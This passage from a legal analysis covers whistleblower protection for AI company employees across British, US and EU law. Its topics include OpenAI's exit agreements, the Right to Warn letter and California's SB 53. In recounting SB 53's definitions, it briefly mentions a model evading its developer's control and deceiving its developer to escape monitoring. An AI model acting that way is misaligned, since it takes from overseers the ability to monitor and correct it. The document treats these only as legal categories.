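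A broader consultation opened on October 12, 2026 and closes on January 8, 2027, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026). The government is considering whether the categories of wrongdoing adequately cover risks from AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Resolving disputes enforcement*, a law firm's guide for employers. It may also drop the requirement that a worker who goes to a regulator must reasonably believe her information is substantially true, which would help workers who see warning signs they cannot confirm. It would keep the public interest test.

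Another proposal would require employers with at least 50 staff to maintain a reporting procedure and follow up on reports. They would have to take proportionate steps to assess each report, but would not have to investigate every one formally. This addresses the problem of ignored warnings more directly than a ban on retaliation can.

The government also wants the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major economic crime, to pay people for information. In *'Moral hazard'*, Ward-Brennan (2026) quotes a lawyer who objects that people would always question the motives of a whistleblower who stood to gain. Osborne Clarke explains that a reward would depend on successful enforcement against a company, such as a conviction. Britain would then pay only for evidence of crime, while continuing to protect the jobs of people who report lawful dangers.

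### Limits of the comparison with the United States

British judges have applied a danger standard for decades without the system breaking down. They have worked out how much factual detail a report needs and how to treat an honest mistake. Parliament narrowed the law in 2013 in response to private disputes over legal obligations. Osborne Clarke's account of the current consultation mentions no proposal to narrow the danger category, and the consultation's question about AI may lead to a broader list of categories.

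It is less clear how often the danger category makes a difference. Since 1974, British employers have had a general duty to protect the public, as far as reasonably practicable, from risks that their work creates. Many workers who report a danger can therefore also allege that their employer is breaching a legal duty. British tribunals may seldom have had to decide the kind of case that divides American courts, in which the danger is serious but plainly lawful.

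British tribunals sit without juries, do not award punitive damages and usually leave each side to pay its own lawyers. A company in New York risks a larger and less predictable award, so it has more reason to settle a weak claim or keep an employee it would rather dismiss.

The biggest difference is that Britain does not have at-will employment. Since the early 1970s, British employers have had to act reasonably and have a fair reason, such as misconduct, poor performance or redundancy, to dismiss an employee who has served a qualifying period. They already kept records and prepared to defend their decisions, so the 1998 Act added a fairly small burden. In most American states, a danger standard would let many employees challenge dismissals that employers currently do not have to explain, so we cannot predict from Britain's experience how many suits would follow.

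Britain's newer employees are a closer comparison to American at-will employees. For most of the time the Act has been in force, employees had to wait one or two years for general protection against unfair dismissal, but whistleblowing protection applies from the first day, according to the CIPD, a professional body for personnel managers. A recent hire who had lost her job therefore had a strong incentive to describe an ordinary dispute as whistleblowing, as an at-will employee might. Separate figures on claims by recent hires would be the best British evidence of whether a danger standard attracts weak suits. That evidence will become harder to collect because, according to Littler's *UK Employment Status Shake-Up Proposed*, the Employment Rights Act 2025 shortens the wait for general protection to six months and removes the cap on compensation.

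## Trade secrets and confidentiality as a reason to restrict disclosures

British law makes it harder for a worker to go to a journalist than to a regulator, partly because a public disclosure can do a company more harm, including through the loss of confidential information. Beyond the three usual rationales, American defenders of the legality requirement can use this concern to argue that fewer secrets will leave a company if the law protects fewer kinds of report.

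### What a company stands to lose

An employee who reports a problem outside the company may have to reveal company secrets, and each report carries some risk that those secrets will reach a rival or a criminal. Requiring that a report concern illegality limits protection to cases where the public has an obvious interest in the facts, because someone may have broken the law.

LawAI points out that if a statute protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. These secrets include training methods and model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign powers reproduce it, so secrecy sometimes protects the public as well as the company.

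However, most safety reports do not need the information that would do the most damage if it leaked:

| Information | Main risk if it leaks | Whether a safety report needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Others can run the model without the company's safeguards | Almost never |
| Training methods | Rivals save years of research | Seldom |
| Unrepaired security flaws | Thieves or hostile states can use them | Yes, if the flaw is the danger |
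| Test results | Rivals learn what an unreleased model can do, and detailed transcripts may help attackers | Usually, though a summary may be enough |
| Incident reports | Embarrassment and lawsuits | Usually, if an incident has occurred |
| Safety plans | Little, unless they describe security measures | Often |

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), a report by four advocacy groups, accepts that a company's safety procedures might meet this definition but argues that a test result showing a serious risk might not. An employee could not safely rely on that distinction, because rivals can also learn from such a result how capable the next model will be.

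The level of detail in a disclosure often matters more than the category of information. The finding that a model helped testers plan a cyberattack in most of their trials is useful to an official but of almost no use to an attacker, though the full transcripts might work as instructions. The evaluator at the frontier developer could explain which tests the company skipped, and why she thinks they matter, without handing over any transcripts or model weights.

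### Menell's proposal and the immunity of 2016

Companies can sue employees who wrongfully disclose trade secrets, and prosecutors can sometimes charge them. Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) that nearly all staff sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), and that companies were increasingly using these agreements and trade secret suits against whistleblowers and their lawyers. Courts recognized a limited privilege to disclose secrets in the public interest, but its boundaries were unclear and most employees had never heard of it.

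In *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection*, Menell (2017) proposed letting employees disclose secrets only to people who already have a duty to keep them. Federal officials face penalties for releasing trade secrets without authorization, and lawyers must protect their clients' confidences. A company could no longer hide that it had broken the law, but its secrets would stay out of competitors' hands. Menell notes that Congress based a section of the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 on an earlier draft of the article.

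That section is now 18 U.S.C. section 1833(b), which GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* reproduces. Its main elements are these:

- It gives an individual immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law. The wording does not mention claims for breach of contract.
- The individual must disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer. Journalists, competitors and outside researchers do not qualify.
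- She must do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".
- Alternatively, she may include the secret in a document filed in a lawsuit or other proceeding, if she files it under seal so that the public cannot read it.
- An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in court, on similar conditions.
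- Employers must mention the immunity in any agreement that governs confidential information, including agreements with contractors and consultants. An employer that does not cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from an employee it failed to notify.
- The immunity does not excuse other unlawful acts, such as breaking into files that the employee had no right to open.

The first reported decision on the immunity involved Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum. In September 2016, a company lawyer interviewed him for an internal investigation of how Unum handled claims. Later that week, he carried several boxes of documents and a laptop out of the office after hours. He returned the laptop but gave the documents to his own lawyer, and Unum sued him. According to Trading Secrets' *Federal Court Rejects Defend Trade Secrets Act Whistleblower Immunity Defense* (2016), a federal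 judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because an employee who claims the immunity must present evidence for it. The judge also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to hand the documents to the court and destroy their copies.

Menell objected in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that an immunity should end such a case before the employee has to pay for a defense. He would have required Unum to produce evidence that Loftus had an improper purpose. His reading fits the word "immunity" better. But Congress made the employee's purpose part of the test by writing "solely", and Unum did not know which documents Loftus had taken or what he planned to do with them.

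### The gap for reports of lawful danger

The federal immunity also requires a suspected violation of law. Suppose the evaluator works in New York and gives confidential test results to a state official after her manager ignores her. If she meets New York's danger standard, section 740 forbids the company to fire her. But the federal immunity does not cover her disclosure because she does not suspect a violation of law, so the company might still be able to sue her.

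Congress had used the same condition before in section 1833, which until 2016 contained an exception for reporting a suspected violation to a government body with authority over it. Menell wanted to help enforce the law, so he didn't need to ask whether the exception should cover more than violations. His safeguards would work equally well for a report of danger, because an official's duty to keep a secret does not depend on whether the company has broken the law.

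The gap mainly exposes an employee for her original report to the official. If she tells only her manager, she has not disclosed a secret to an outsider and needs no immunity. If she is unsure whether a danger is also illegal, she may have enough of a suspicion to consult a lawyer. If the company then dismisses her, the dismissal may itself violate section 740, which gives her lawyer a suspected violation to investigate. She can also put the secret in a sealed court filing, because that part of the immunity does not require her to allege any particular kind of wrong.

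Other defenses might cover that report. The information may not be a trade secret. The privilege that courts recognized before 2016 also survives, and it may help her more here than the statute does. Under the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, the privilege depends on the nature of the information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the employee obtained the information. The Restatement lists information relevant to public health or safety, separately from information about crimes, as an example of information whose disclosure courts are likely to protect. Federal prosecution is unlikely because the main offense requires intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically.

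The outcome of a claim that an employee breached her NDA is harder to predict. LawAI notes that courts sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce these agreements against whistleblowers. But a judge who looks for public policy only in statutes, as Wisconsin judges do in wrongful discharge cases, might find none that covers a danger that breaks no law. The company's losses from a confidential report would probably be small, so it might recover little even if it won. The employee would still have to pay for her defense, and she cannot know which of these arguments a judge will accept.

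### The European rule on misconduct and wrongdoing

The European Union adopted its Trade Secrets Directive in the same year as the American Act. Article 5 requires courts to reject a company's claim against someone who disclosed a trade secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and did so to protect the general public interest. Because illegal activity is listed separately, "misconduct" and "wrongdoing" presumably cover some lawful conduct.

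It is less clear that they cover every lawful danger. Releasing a model without running tests that no rule requires might count as misconduct if all other developers run them, but probably not if experts disagree about whether the tests are useful. Article 5 therefore gives the evaluator a better argument than the American immunity does, though she might still lose.

European law also allows disclosure to a wider range of recipients. Article 5 does not limit disclosures of wrongdoing to officials and lawyers, and it has a separate exception for freedom of expression, as Dennemeyer's *Trade secrets versus whistleblower protection* explains. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, protected a public disclosure in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). An employee of the accounting firm PwC had given a journalist confidential documents about multinational companies' tax practices,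 which nobody had shown to be illegal. The court decided that the public interest in the information outweighed all the harm from its disclosure, even though the employee had stolen data and broken his duty of professional secrecy.

A law this tolerant of press disclosures would worry a frontier developer far more than one that protects only disclosures to officials. But a legislature could protect reports of misconduct and danger, as Europe partly does, and still require employees to make them in confidence to an official or a lawyer, as the United States does.

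### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. According to Piper's account, quoted in Willison (2024), an employee who refused to sign or later broke the promise could lose all her vested equity, the share of the company she had already earned. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, stood to lose nearly $2 million.

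The need to protect trade secrets cannot justify a promise this broad. Bullock and Arnold (2025) observe in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the promise would have stopped former employees from criticizing OpenAI even if they relied only on publicly known facts.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the equity provision and that the company had never used it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork and released most former staff from them (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). It did not release former employees from agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticize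 them. Ordinary confidentiality obligations remained in force.

Whistleblowers then took the dispute to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asking it in a letter of July 1 to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. They alleged, among other things, that OpenAI required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). Their lawyers argued that the agreements might also violate the notice rules in the 2016 Act (Whistleblower Network News, *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*). In a letter to Altman of August 1, Senator Chuck Grassley worried that the agreements might be stifling reports to regulators (Grassley 2024). The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025, according to Wilson and colleagues.

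### The Right to Warn letter and OpenAI's later policy

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter. Six of them, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They also considered existing whistleblower laws inadequate, because those laws deal mainly with illegal conduct and no regulation yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

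The signatories asked AI companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, promote open criticism, and set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. Their most controversial request was that companies not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The letter's signatories accepted that employees who criticized a company's technology should respect its trade secrets and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They also thought employees should use a company's anonymous process before going public, once an adequate one existed, but should remain free to warn the public directly until then. The proposal therefore covered a wide range of concerns but set an order for whom to tell, much as British law does.

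OpenAI has since adopted part of this. In a policy published in January, OpenAI (2026) promises not to retaliate against employees who raise AI safety concerns in good faith, including concerns about gaps in testing before a launch. Employees do not have to allege a violation of law, and they may report to public authorities without telling the company first. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns for such policies, called this one the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company.

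The policy would help the evaluator, but a company can revise its own policy more easily than a legislature can repeal a statute. The policy also leaves the company wide discretion over what to do with a warning. The compliance team may close a safety concern after finding that the right people made a business decision on sufficient information. Taking documents out of OpenAI's computer systems still counts as misconduct unless the law protects it, and the law may not protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law.

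### Why an unenforceable agreement can still silence people

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the agency about a possible violation of securities law, including by using a confidentiality agreement. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the agency can penalize a company for the agreement itself, without showing that it silenced anyone. They want Congress to give AI employees a similar rule, because a statute that only makes NDAs unenforceable helps an employee after she has taken the risk of speaking.

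The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that by November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 enforcement actions over attempts to impede reports (*Protections for Whistleblowers and Others*, 2026). Eleven came in fiscal year 2024, the most in any year since the program began in 2011, and the largest penalty was $18 million. According to the same report, the Federal Trade Commission has warned that contracts that impede its investigations are unenforceable, but it cannot protect the people who talk to it from retaliation. OSHA refuses to approve settlements that would stop an employee from reporting to the government in future.

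GAO interviewed specialists from six organizations that advise whistleblowers or employers. Most said that broad or unclear NDAs discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. Some added that the cost of a legal fight also discourages reports. GAO chose this small group for its experience, so the interviews do not show how many reports are lost. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who made a similar point in an anonymous survey, saying that using a government channel would have breached confidentiality agreements with the company.

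Protecting only reports of illegality makes this uncertainty worse. An employee with a broad NDA has to work out both whether it is enforceable and whether the danger she knows about breaks any law. Rule 21F-17 covers only securities violations, so AI employees have had to describe safety problems as frauds on investors. One theory is that a company commits this fraud if it publicly promises safety measures and then ignores them. Wilson and colleagues point out that employees of a company that promised nothing would then have no violation to report, however dangerous its models were.

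### Whether secrecy justifies a limit on subject matter

A rule that distinguishes reports by legality does not reliably separate those that contain many secrets from those that contain few, because a report of a crime can contain more confidential information than a report of a lawful danger. An employee who thinks her company is illegally exporting model weights may need to describe its security systems in detail, whereas Coward's warning about an understaffed psychiatric ward contained no trade secrets.

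*Trade Secrets and Whistleblower Disclosures* (Berkowitz, 2017) describes, for employers' lawyers, an internal auditor who sends a bank's confidential documents to the SEC and *The New York Times*, and gives his mother files containing customers' Social Security numbers for safekeeping. If he suspected a crime, his report to the SEC would meet a requirement that reports concern illegality, but that requirement would not limit his other disclosures. A rule limiting who can receive disclosures would exclude the newspaper and his mother, and a rule limiting how much can be disclosed would exclude the Social Security numbers.

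The expected loss from leaks is roughly the number of reports times the chance that each leaks times the harm from a leak. Suppose employees make 20 confidential reports a year, each has a 1 percent chance of leaking, and a leak would cost $50 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If a legality requirement excluded half of the reports, the loss would fall to $5 million, but officials would also lose half of the warnings. If a rule instead kept weights, code and attack instructions out of the reports, so that a leak cost only $5 million, the expected loss would fall to $1 million and officials would still receive every warning. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how limits on content can protect secrets while keeping less information from officials.

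Defenders of protecting only reports of illegality can argue that companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their lawful business private, but not in hiding crimes. This is a better argument than the number of leaks. Officials can also prosecute a crime they learn about, but they may have no power to act on a lawful danger, so the public gains less from the company's loss of privacy in that case.

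The first point has the same weakness as the argument about managers' autonomy. The immunity also covers mistaken suspicions, so officials already receive secrets about lawful conduct. The second point is a good reason to choose recipients carefully, but information can be useful to an official who has no power to punish anyone. For instance, she could warn the operators of a power grid about a likely attack or tell legislators that a rule is needed.

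Other safety laws require companies to share trade secrets whether or not anyone has broken the law. A federal rule on highly hazardous chemicals, for example, requires employers to give trade secrets to people who need them to investigate an accident or audit a plant, though employers can ask for a confidentiality agreement. Wilson and colleagues would similarly extend the 2016 immunity to confidential reports to the government about significant risks to public welfare. They add that few whistleblowers are known to have damaged a company by revealing its trade secrets. This is only modestly reassuring, because a company may never discover how a rival learned its methods, and past experience comes mostly from industries whose secrets were less dangerous.

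### The strongest reply from companies

Companies can still object to giving the government their most sensitive information. When OpenAI (2026) announced its policy, it distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. It said that it still prohibits revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, because its technology affects national security. If a hostile state obtained the weights of a powerful model, the company could not get them back, and any damages it recovered from an employee would be small compared with the harm.

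The 2016 immunity does little to prevent this. It covers disclosures to any federal, state or local official, including those who lack secure computer systems and don't understand AI. Even large agencies lose data. In 2015 the federal personnel office revealed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people. Officials may also choose to publish what they receive. *Free the Information* argues that many federal agencies already have legal authority to release companies' secrets, including genuine trade secrets, when this serves the public interest. If that is right, Menell's trusted intermediaries offer companies less protection than he supposed.

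This reply supports strict rules about who may receive a report and what it may contain. A statute could name one office with secure systems and technical staff, as LawAI suggests, and forbid that office to publish the secrets it receives. The statute could also withhold protection from anyone who discloses model weights, or who gives more detail about an unrepaired flaw than the office needs. Employees should still be able to report that such a flaw exists, because repairing it protects the company's secrets. A federal AI whistleblower bill introduced in 2025 would cover reports of flaws that could let outsiders steal model weights, according to Bullock and Arnold.

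The reply gives much less support to protecting only reports of illegality. If a hostile state obtained a model's weights, they would be equally dangerous whether an employee had disclosed them to prove a crime or to explain a lawful risk. If an agency cannot keep secrets safe, that is a reason to restrict both kinds of report.

Limits on what whistleblowers may disclose can be hard to follow. Judges once required some whistleblowers to show that they had disclosed only relevant information, and Menell wanted clearer rules partly because a layman can easily misjudge what is relevant. Employees would find it easier to comply if the law let them report in two stages. The evaluator could first describe the skipped tests and the likely danger in general terms, and the office could then ask for particular documents through a secure system. But the company might dismiss her between the two stages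 and cut off her access to its files. The office would then need the power to order the company to preserve and produce the records. Without that power, it might have only her account of what they contained.

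## How lawmakers have drawn the line for AI employees since 2024

Judges in cases like *Geary* and *Pierce* left legislators to decide when to protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. California's legislators took up that question for AI in 2024. The law they eventually passed protects such reports only if they come from certain employees and concern the largest dangers.

### SB 1047 and the expert report

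State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the first bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have let employees report noncompliance to the Labor Commissioner or the Attorney General, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of Wiener's next bill. San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, reports that SB 1047 would also have covered contractors, advisers and board members, and reports of any risk of serious harm. Covering reports of danger would have made little difference in the gravest cases. The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, so an employee who thought a release was that dangerous would normally have thought it illegal too.

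Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting partly that it selected models by size and cost, and asked a group of experts to advise the state. In their final report, published in June 2025, the experts observed that many whistleblower laws focus on violations, and that a company could release a model without following its own safety policy and break no law. They tentatively suggested that lawmakers "may consider protections that cover a broader range" of activities. Public Press lists them as recommending protection for reports of any safety risk, which goes further than that passage.

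Wiener's next bill, SB 53, contained a danger standard in March 2025, before the final report appeared. Unlike SB 1047, it did not forbid dangerous releases, so an employee could easily find a serious danger but no violation. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), staff argued that most government bodies lacked the expertise to evaluate these models without inside information. They also cited the industry's "regulatory vacuum" as a reason to protect people who raise concerns. Judges who follow the democratic-deference rationale instead treat a lack of rules as a reason to rule against the employee.

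### How the drafts changed

The bill grew during the summer to include rules on transparency and incident reports, and its whistleblower clauses became narrower:

| | March 2025 draft | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report a lawful danger | Employees | All employees, plus contractors, advisers and board members who work on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
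| What she must have reasonable cause to believe | The developer's activities pose a "critical risk" | The developer's activities pose a "catastrophic risk" | The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Minimum harm | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
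| Which cyberattacks count | Any | Any that a model conducts or assists | Only those a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection helped employees in July by lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50, but most of the other changes hurt them.

The July draft protected employees whatever their jobs and used the phrase "assessing, managing, or addressing" only to decide which contractors and advisers it covered. Public Press reports that amendments between September 2 and 5 applied a similar test to employees. Contractors lost their protection, so the law does not cover outside auditors or red-teamers, specialists hired to find dangerous behavior in companies' models.

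It is unclear who asked for each change. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told a hearing on September 11 that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Wiener's staff told Public Press that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the participants. The surviving letters and interviews show what people argued, but not which arguments persuaded Wiener.

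### Who may report what under SB 53

Section 1102.5 already protects employees who report violations of state law, so it protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of SB 53. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts this protection as SB 53's major success, because the law created many new duties that a developer can violate.

Only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. The term means an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The law does not protect her if she goes to the press.

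The danger must result from a catastrophic risk. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will materially contribute to the required harm in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
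- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government and from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form.

These conditions exclude some serious dangers. LawAI points out that a model might threaten hundreds of lives through separate events at different times without any single incident reaching the threshold. At the September hearing, Wiener mentioned models that had encouraged children to kill themselves and said the bill's definitions might or might not cover such harm. A single death falls below the threshold, whereas some courts have accepted a threat to one person under New York's danger standard.

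The September wording also may not protect employees who report a risk of purely financial harm. A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property and hurt nobody could be a catastrophic risk, but the employee must also reasonably believe that there is a danger to public health or safety, and a purely financial loss may not qualify. The July draft did not have this problem because it required only a catastrophic risk.

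The limit on who may report a danger that breaks no law resembles the distinction Pomeroy drew in *Geary* between a salesman and an employee whose job requires expert judgment about safety. The limit is sensible because safety staff can usually assess a model's risks better than their colleagues can. But an engineer in another department may discover a danger by accident, and she would have to find a violation or persuade a covered colleague to report the danger.

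The boundary of who is covered is also uncertain. LawAI suggests that a court could include anyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident. A stricter court might include only staff who deal with catastrophic risk. An employee near the boundary would have to speak up before knowing whether the law covered her. The evaluator at the frontier developer would very probably be covered.

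### Whether harm must already have happened

Commentators disagree about whether SB 53 protects a warning made before anyone has been hurt. Public Press marks such warnings as "not protected" in a table, although its article makes an exception for employees who predict a catastrophe. When Public Press asked Wiener, he said he thought the law protected warnings made before or after harm.

The text supports Wiener. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk", so an employee can report one before anything has gone wrong.

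The confusion probably comes from the separate term "critical safety incident". Three of its four types require actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The term determines which incidents companies must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also helps define covered employees as those responsible for dealing with the *risk* of such incidents, but it does not limit what they may report.

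Harm can still matter when an employee reports a violation. An employee who reports that her company concealed an incident must reasonably believe that a reportable incident occurred, which usually means that someone was hurt.

Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported an early draft, told Public Press that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe, not proof, but she is right that the threshold is hard to apply. An evaluator may know that a model can break into hospital networks without knowing whether an attack would seriously injure 20 patients or 200.

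SB 53 may protect reports of improbable disasters better than Britain's "likely" test does, because it covers foreseeable and material risks, and a risk can be both even if the disaster will probably never happen. A California court could remove this advantage by reading the law's phrase "specific and substantial danger" to require a high probability of harm.

### The demand for a bright line

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association made the administrability argument in a joint letter quoted in the committee's September analysis. They wrote that the state's existing protections are "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal so there are clear lines". They added that researchers disagree about what counts as risky, so employers need a "brightline threshold" for reports. They also objected to a special standard for one industry.

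Their examples weaken the argument. They cited Labor Code section 6310, which protects complaints about unsafe working conditions, and said the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. They were wrong about Sarbanes-Oxley, which concerns securities violations and fraud. But if they considered a standard based on danger workable for public companies, it is hard to see why it would be unworkable for AI developers.

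SB 53's numerical threshold partly satisfies the demand for a bright line. An employer can be confident that complaints about biased answers or minor errors fall outside the danger clause. An employee with a serious concern is much less certain of her position because she must estimate the number of victims, which can make the threshold harder for her to apply than New York's vaguer rule. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will deter potential whistleblowers.

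The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, objected in July that developers might face investigation over what a model could enable "rather than what it has demonstrably done". This fairly describes the difficulty of judging forecasts. But a rule that protected employees only after a model had demonstrably done harm would leave them unprotected when a warning is most useful.

### Abuse, secrets and contractors

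In their July letter, the business groups asked for more protection against abuse by whistleblowers, which they thought could damage a developer's trade secrets, intellectual property and reputation. They worried that even a law limited to people who work on the relevant risks could cover a large group. Sunny Gandhi, a vice president at Encode, gave a similar reason for accepting the narrower version. He told Public Press that if too many people had access to the protections, the number who might use them unfairly "goes really high". He also took seriously the companies' fear of losing trade secrets or being "dragged in public or in private".

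Gandhi's reasons combine the employer-autonomy rationale with the concern about secrecy. Fewer eligible employees should mean fewer unfounded complaints, and his acceptance of the limit carries some weight because his organization wanted the bill to pass. But the limit is a poorly targeted way to protect secrets. The safety staff who kept their protection often know about dangerous capabilities and unrepaired flaws, which are some of the most sensitive information.

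SB 53 protects secrets more directly by limiting who can receive reports. It also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Before passing a report to other officials, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

The business groups gave a different reason for excluding contractors. They feared that calling contractors "employees" in this law might lead courts to misclassify them for other purposes. To avoid this, they proposed defining a "covered person" as either an employee or a contractor. The final law excluded contractors instead, so the fear of misclassification cannot explain the exclusion.

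### The "layoff shield"

Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post published shortly before the final vote, made a more detailed argument from employer autonomy. An employee who expects to lose her job could claim retaliation and ask a court for an injunction, an order that stops the dismissal while the case continues. She would only need to show reasonable cause to believe a violation had occurred, and the company could not suspend the order during an appeal. The writer called this a "layoff shield" that would put heavy pressure on companies to settle weak claims.

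The drafts partly answered this by saying that a temporary order could not prevent a developer from disciplining or dismissing someone for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim. That wording does not quite fit an ordinary layoff, since a company that closes a department is not punishing anyone's conduct. But the employee would still need reasonable cause to believe that the company had retaliated against her, which would be difficult if it had dismissed 40 colleagues at the same time.

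The newsletter suggested requiring initial evidence of a link between the report and the dismissal, making employees who file meritless claims pay costs or post a bond, and allowing quick appeals. The evidence requirement and quick appeals would protect employers with little burden on honest whistleblowers, but a bond might deter an employee who had just lost her salary from filing a claim.

None of this is a reason to protect only reports of illegality, because California employees who report violations can also seek injunctions, according to LawAI. Weaker injunctions would also leave AI employees with uncertain remedies. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for not providing compensatory and punitive damages and predicts litigation over what employees can recover. LawAI thinks they can recover damages, but notes that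 the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

The newsletter's writer also objected to the anonymous reporting channel that SB 53 requires large developers to create. Employees who use it receive monthly updates, and the company must regularly inform its directors about their reports. The writer predicted that plaintiffs' lawyers would use the resulting records to show that directors had known of a problem, and that companies would respond with defensive paperwork.

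That risk is real, but the records also give a company a financial reason to act on an internal warning. The newsletter's proposal to send reports to a board committee and escalate only important ones would keep most of that incentive.

The democratic-deference rationale hardly came up in the debate over the danger clause, since legislators were making the decision themselves. The business groups used a version of it against a different provision, which let the Attorney General redefine which developers the law covered. Wiener replaced that provision with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology, which leave the decision to the legislature.

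### How a published safety framework becomes a legal rule

SB 53 also protects warnings in a way that keeps the legality requirement. It makes some of a company's own safety promises legally binding.

In California, a large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. If a company promises in its framework to test every model's ability to conduct cyberattacks before release, and then skips the test, it may be breaking state law. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe this can report it under section 1102.5.

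This would change the outcome for an employee like Coward, who relied on her hospital's internal standards. If those standards had been in a large frontier developer's published framework, she could have reported a violation. A court could compare what the company did with what it had promised, without having to decide how much testing is enough. This meets the main requirement of the administrability rationale, and it respects the employer's autonomy because the company wrote the promise itself.

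The weakness is that the company also chooses how much to promise. The July draft required large developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The business groups objected that a published protocol should not stop developers from adopting better methods. The enacted law requires a large developer only to describe how it "approaches" subjects such as capability thresholds and outside assessments. A company could write that it conducts the evaluations it considers appropriate, and an employee would then struggle to show that it had skipped one.

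A company can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days after a material change. It could therefore arguably drop a test, release a model and explain the change afterward. The explanation would be public, however, and a developer that dropped a safety test shortly before a major release could expect criticism.

SB 53 creates other legal duties that can support a report. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. An employee who knows that a summary describes tests nobody ran would have a strong whistleblower claim, even if the tests were optional.

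### New York relies on its general statute

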